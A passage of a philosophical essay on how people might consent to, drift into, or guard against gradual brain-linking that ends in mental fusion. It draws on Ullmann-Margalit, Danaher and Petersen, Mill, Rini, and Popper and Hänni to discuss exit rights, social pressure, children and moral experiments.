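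Alexander concludes that slippery slopes are real when a change affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later changes. The pills affect Gandhi's willingness. Alexander illustrates ability with a country whose citizens have let the government monitor all their communications and so cannot secretly organise against a coup. Links between minds could affect both. By stage 4, most people might not object to the next stage, and those who did would find it hard to plan opposition in private.

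A series of reasonable steps can also end badly for someone whose values never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that passes electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may collect $10,000 for going up one setting, a change too small to feel, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He always prefers the next setting to the one he is on, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000 with $10 million.

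The self-torturer will find out that he has made a mistake, because he will be in pain and want to go back. Someone who reaches stage 6 may feel no regret, since her values will have changed. The path to fusion could therefore be as bad a choice as his without anyone who takes it coming to regret it.

If Ana rejected every later move that conflicted with her stage-0 values, she would be protected, but she would also be unable to learn. Under this rule, someone who grew up accepting slavery in 1780, and whose values supported only milder treatment for slaves, could never have become an abolitionist. Ana therefore needs a way to tell whether she is learning or merely going along with each change.

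### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways people's lives change direction. A person opts when she makes a choice that she knows is irreversible and will transform her beliefs and desires. Afterwards, she continues to measure her life against the option she rejected. King Edward VIII may have opted when he gave up the throne for the woman he loved.

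A convert also knows that her life is changing, but she feels she has no choice, and she comes to see her old life as wrong. A drifter knows she is making decisions but doesn't notice that any of them is big. She can see only later that a series of small steps settled the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites reports that some people enter careers, marriages and even lives of crime this way.

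Ana would be opting if she read the clinic's full description of stage 6 and signed up for it. Her partner might convert after one evening of shared moods and decide that separate life had been selfish. But the gradual path mostly encourages drifting, because people would decide at each stage whether to install a small improvement without ever having to decide whether to fuse.

Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take a big decision in small, reversible steps makes deciding harder to distinguish from drifting. A professor who teaches abroad for a term before moving there permanently can look like a drifter from the outside, but she knows what she is considering and can still go home. Ullmann-Margalit thinks drifters sometimes deceive themselves by ignoring signs that a first commitment will lead to something they can't undo. The gradual approach to fusion is sensible only while people can undo each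 step and keep asking whether they want to reach stage 6.

Even someone who opts knowingly may not choose well. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having them. He finally had a child, became boring, and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly, but she still wonders how anyone could assess whether he had opted "right", and on whose behalf they would be answering.

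It is also puzzling how a person could change her own values on purpose. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) presents this as a dilemma. If Ana's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was. If they conflict with the old ones, the change happens to her rather than being something she does. Callard answers that a person's efforts can depend on the values she is trying to reach, as the music student's do.

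Suppose Ana accepts shared moods to understand her partner better. After six months, she can check whether she understands him better. If she does, and can say what more she hopes to understand at stage 3, she is probably learning. If she doesn't, but wants to go on because evenings alone now bore her, she is drifting.

How the clinic asks could affect the answer. McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, consider whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to begin with. If Ana has no settled view about stage 4, a screen that offers her only "yes" and "remind me tomorrow" may help create the approval the clinic then records.

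### Is it possible to consent to fusion?

Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should join without consenting. They suggest that the Borg are villains because they do not ask for consent, though they add that it may only look this way to individualists. This qualification raises the objection that if consent matters because people are separate, a society that gives up separateness would seem to have no use for it.

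Danaher and Petersen accept that consent might lose its importance in a fully fused society. But they think that anyone who wants to change an individualist society, such as those many people live in now, should respect its main moral constraints while changing it. At the intermediate stages, where the individual and the collective might have roughly equal moral standing, they say people could still have reason to require consent, "even if only for legacy reasons".

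On this view, however, consent would count for less as the steps became harder to undo. At stage 0, Ana's refusal would be enough to stop the clinic from giving her a device for silent messages. At stage 5, when the next step was permanent, her refusal might be only one consideration among several. It would be safer to require consent for as long as anyone can refuse, and this rule would impose no burden if nobody separate were left to ask.

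Another objection is that consenting to fusion would be like consenting to slavery. Danaher and Petersen reply that people who dissolve completely would have no frustrated self left inside. That addresses the suffering of slaves, but John Stuart Mill objected to voluntary slavery for a different reason. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who sells himself permanently gives up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice. Complete fusion would also give up that freedom permanently, however pleasant it was.

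Danaher and Petersen's comparison with euthanasia is a better reply to Mill, because death also ends all of a person's later choices. Anyone who thinks a patient can rationally agree to die cannot say that consent is invalid simply because it cannot later be withdrawn.

But assisted dying also shows how much protection such a choice may need. In Oregon, which has allowed it since 1997, two doctors must agree that a patient is likely to die within six months. Patients take the drug themselves and can change their minds until they swallow it, and many who get a prescription never use it. At stage 5, Ana would decide after years of sharing her partner's thoughts, and she might not be able to tell his wish to fuse from her own.

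At stage 0 she can therefore decide for herself but knows little about fusion, while by stage 5 she knows far more but may no longer be deciding alone. The clinic could reduce this problem by disconnecting her for several months before the final step and asking during that time whether she wants to take it, while she still remembers what stage 5 was like. If the clinic could no longer disconnect her safely, she would already have passed the point of no return, and it should have asked for her consent before she did.

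The clinic should also tell Ana at the start how often people who accept the mood link end up fused. Without that figure she would be badly informed, even if she knew everything else about the link. Suppose nine in ten people at stage 2 (shared moods) go on to stage 4, and nine in ten of those go on to stage 6 (fusion). Then 81 per cent of the people who accept shared moods end up fused (0.9 × 0.9).

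### Could a right to leave be worthless?

A right to withdraw protects Ana only if there is a way out and she is still able to want it. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that people always remain able to want it. She thinks that after a deep enough change, the idea of reversing one's own decision may make no sense. A person might wish to be her old self again, but only as she might wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild.

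An unused right can still be valuable. Happily married people may never think about divorce, but the right to it protects them because they would want it if the marriage turned cruel. So it would not matter much if Ana never wished to leave a good link, as long as she could come to wish it if the link were harming her. Without that ability, her right to leave would not protect her, and the clinic could grant it without any risk of losing a customer.

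A link that expires would end whether or not Ana wanted to leave. The clinic could shut it off after six months, keep it off for a month, and reconnect her only if she asked. This should work well for shared moods. At later stages, a sudden return to solitude might be so unpleasant that she would ask to reconnect just for relief, so the break would have to last long enough for the shock to pass. At stage 6, an expiry date would help only if separation could bring Ana back.

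Going back can also leave people worse off than if they had never started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Broome's example of Abraham, who sets out for the mountain to sacrifice his son Isaac. If he turns back at its foot, Isaac lives, but Abraham has badly damaged the boy's trust, so this is still worse than never having set out. Similarly, if Ana's partner has felt through the link how bored she is by his stories, switching it off won't make him forget.

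Ana could also bind herself in advance. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could swear to stop after five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Ana could sign an instruction at stage 0 forbidding the clinic to take her beyond stage 2. But at stage 2 she may want to go further, just as the slightly less peaceful Gandhi would rather set his limit five pills later. She might also be right to go further, because she would know more than she did when she signed.

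The clinic could treat the instruction as a reason for delay. Always enforcing it would prevent Ana from ever acting on what she had learned, while dropping it whenever she asked would make it useless. Under a delay, Ana would have to spend three months unlinked before going further, and explain to someone she had chosen beforehand, such as her sister, what had changed her mind. Her sister would have no veto, but she might notice if Ana could give no reason.

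Alexander's lines can be arbitrary because they only need to give people a definite place to stop. A less arbitrary line on the path to fusion is the last stage from which a person can return without needing the group's permission or anyone else's memories. Nobody yet knows which stage that would be, and finding out should be one of the first aims of research on links.

### What happens to people who refuse?

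Danaher and Petersen rule out coercion, but refusing can become very costly without anyone using force. Suppose everyone in Ana's town would rate life as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Situation | Rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a link | 7 |
| Everybody has a link | 5 |
| Nearly everybody else has a link, and I do not | 3 |

If employers pay the first few hundred people to join, others may follow to avoid being left out. Once most have joined, anyone who still refuses can raise her rating from 3 to 5 by joining too. Eventually everybody is at 5, although they would all have preferred to stay at 7. Each person consented, and none made a mistake, given what the others were doing. Individual consent is therefore not enough to show that the change was good for them.

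People who refuse a link cannot reasonably demand that nothing around them change. Someone without a car has no right to stop her neighbours from driving, but she can expect the town to keep its pavements. Similarly, the law could require hospitals, courts and schools to serve people without links, and employers who insist on a link to show that the job needs one. These protections would cost more per person as fewer people used them. A town should therefore agree on them early, while most voters still know what living without a link is like.

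Pressure at home is harder to regulate. If Ana's partner tells her that he wants a closer relationship than she can accept, and that he may leave, he is being honest about what he wants. She may give in because she is afraid of losing him, and no law could prevent this without forbidding him to speak. But the clinic could talk to her alone, and it should refuse to link her if she says she is only there to save the relationship.

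### Children who grow up linked

Parents cannot avoid influencing what their children value. As the philosopher Regina Rini put it when discussing her 2015 essay on the future of morality, "we can't not educate our children". Parents who praise their own link at dinner are influencing their children as parents always have, and a teenager can still reject their view.

A link implanted in infancy is different because the child's brain may develop around it, as the Hogan twins' brains developed around theirs. The child might never have a separate point of view from which to reject it. Her parents might have left her unable to want anything other than fusion, which goes further than teaching her to want it.

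Waiting also carries a risk. Children learn languages more easily than adults do, and the same might be true of links. If parents made their daughter wait until she was eighteen, she might always be clumsy at something her friends did without thinking. But missing some closeness by starting late is a smaller risk than never having been separate, which might leave a child unable to make the decision at all. A device that a ten-year-old can switch off when she is annoyed with her mother is not very different from a telephone and raises much less concern.

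### May one generation shape the values of the next?

Societies could influence people not yet born more deliberately than any parent can. Rini points out that planners increasingly know how to make a socially useful choice the easy one. Gene editing might one day also affect how readily people trust others or favour their own ethnic group, although nobody could program a particular moral belief. A government that wanted its citizens to accept fusion in 2100 might start by using gene editing to make future generations a little more trusting.

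Rini sees a case for such influence. If people today can make later generations more caring, it seems they should, especially since ending racism and repairing the injustices of climate change will take more than one lifetime. But she also objects that people would have to be very confident in their own values, and they can hardly settle, for instance, what their great-grandchildren should think about copying forms of media that do not exist yet. Those who benefit from existing power would probably control the technology, and they might produce generations less willing to question that power.

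Her last reason is that the attempt may disrespect the free agency of future people. They would see "our thumbprint on their moral scale" and might rightly resent an influence they could not escape. Even if the influence worked so well that they did not resent it, that would not justify it, because a government could then excuse any manipulation by making it thorough.

One can reply that something will shape people's values anyway. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) note in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* that philosophers have identified various ways technology changes people's norms, values, beliefs and practices. Even if no government or school tried to influence attitudes to links, the companies selling them would. Rini herself suspects that people's moral attitudes already reflect economic forces. Those who want to preserve individualism would also be influencing values,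 for example by writing a right to mental privacy into a constitution.

This reply shows that people cannot avoid influencing future people's values, but not that every way of doing so is equally acceptable. A school could teach the arguments for and against links, and its pupils could reject both the lesson and the links. If their grandparents had instead edited the pupils' genes to make them less suspicious, the pupils would find it harder to question that decision. Rini's charge of disrespect is strong against influence that weakens people's ability to question it, but much weaker against influence that gives them reasons.

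In the discussion below her essay, Rini said that societies have already taken account of the effects of teaching but not of the new technologies, which she suspects will be more powerful. A reader replied that the new methods might not be so different, since universal education and telecommunications had already transformed how people pass on their ethics. The reader also argued that people could reverse a genetic change, but this is too optimistic, because a generation can undo a change only if it still wants to.

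If it would be wrong for a government to wear down children's wish for privacy so that they accept links at twenty, it would also be wrong for an advertiser to do so for profit. A society that takes Rini's objection seriously has to regulate commercial influence as well as refrain from exerting its own influence.

### What could experiments teach?

Danaher and Petersen want people to experiment with new values as well as think about them. *Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni 2023) defends such experiments in general. Suppose you usually tell kind lies about your friends' clothes, but one day you tell Alice that her dress doesn't suit her. She is a little hurt, but thanks you and changes clothes, as you predicted. You might still find that honesty now seems less wrong than you had expected, and so learn something about morality even though you were right about the facts.

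Thought experiments may not be an adequate substitute. Popper and Hänni describe a 2018 study in which people had to decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five mice receive one. Those who believed the situation was real were more likely to shock the single mouse than people who only imagined such a choice. Popper and Hänni add that people can always escape an imaginary dilemma by no longer thinking about it. During a trial, Ana can't escape her partner's bad mood the way she can put down a novel about shared minds when it becomes uncomfortable.

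Experiments of this kind carry a moral risk, because if you act to find out whether something is wrong, there must be a fair chance that it is. Popper and Hänni think the risk is often worth taking because the lesson can improve later choices. But they say you should not experiment if you were going to die immediately after advising Alice and nobody else would learn from what you did.

By this reasoning, a mild link is a much better experiment than complete fusion. After a month of shared moods, Ana can use what she has learned to decide what to do next, whereas complete fusion may leave no separate Ana to decide. Other people could learn from her example, but she would have taken all the risk for their benefit.

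Popper and Hänni argue that society should subsidise moral experiments because everyone gains from the results. For trials of mild links, this could mean free treatment and generous compensation for injuries. For complete fusion, large payments would attract people who needed the money, while richer people could wait and read the findings.

A trial of shared memories would also put the volunteers' friends at risk, because it would expose the secrets of people who had never agreed to take part. Mill thought society should tolerate "experiments in living" that mainly concern the people who try them, but could forbid experiments that violate duties to others. Researchers should at least require volunteers to warn their friends.

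The results would also be difficult to interpret. Popper and Hänni treat people's moral intuitions as the main evidence from a moral experiment, while admitting that these intuitions are messy and possibly biased. A link might change those intuitions directly, which would make them unreliable evidence about whether the link was good. A reader of Rini's essay similarly asked what measure anyone could use to test a change to someone's morals, and noted that a bad result might last for the rest of that person's life.

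Researchers could partly avoid this problem by recording things outsiders can check, such as whether linked couples still disagree, whether they catch each other's mistakes, whether they treat strangers any better, and how many give up the link. They could also randomly assign volunteers to start now or a year later and compare the two groups, to avoid mistaking the habits of unusually sociable people for effects of the link.

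Small trials could still miss rare harms. Suppose a link permanently destroys the ability to want to leave in one user out of a hundred. A trial with 60 volunteers would have about a 55 per cent chance (0.99^60) of including no such case. If the researchers then reported no problem and a million people bought the link, about 10,000 of them would lose that ability.

Even a large, successful trial of mild links would be weak evidence about permanent fusion. Volunteers may relax and enjoy the experience because they know they can stop, and permanent fusion would take that assurance away. A trial that linked sixty people in a city of separate ones also could not show what life would be like for those who refused after most of the city had joined. Researchers could study that by linking most of a small town, but the residents who refused would then be part of an experiment they had not agreed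 to.
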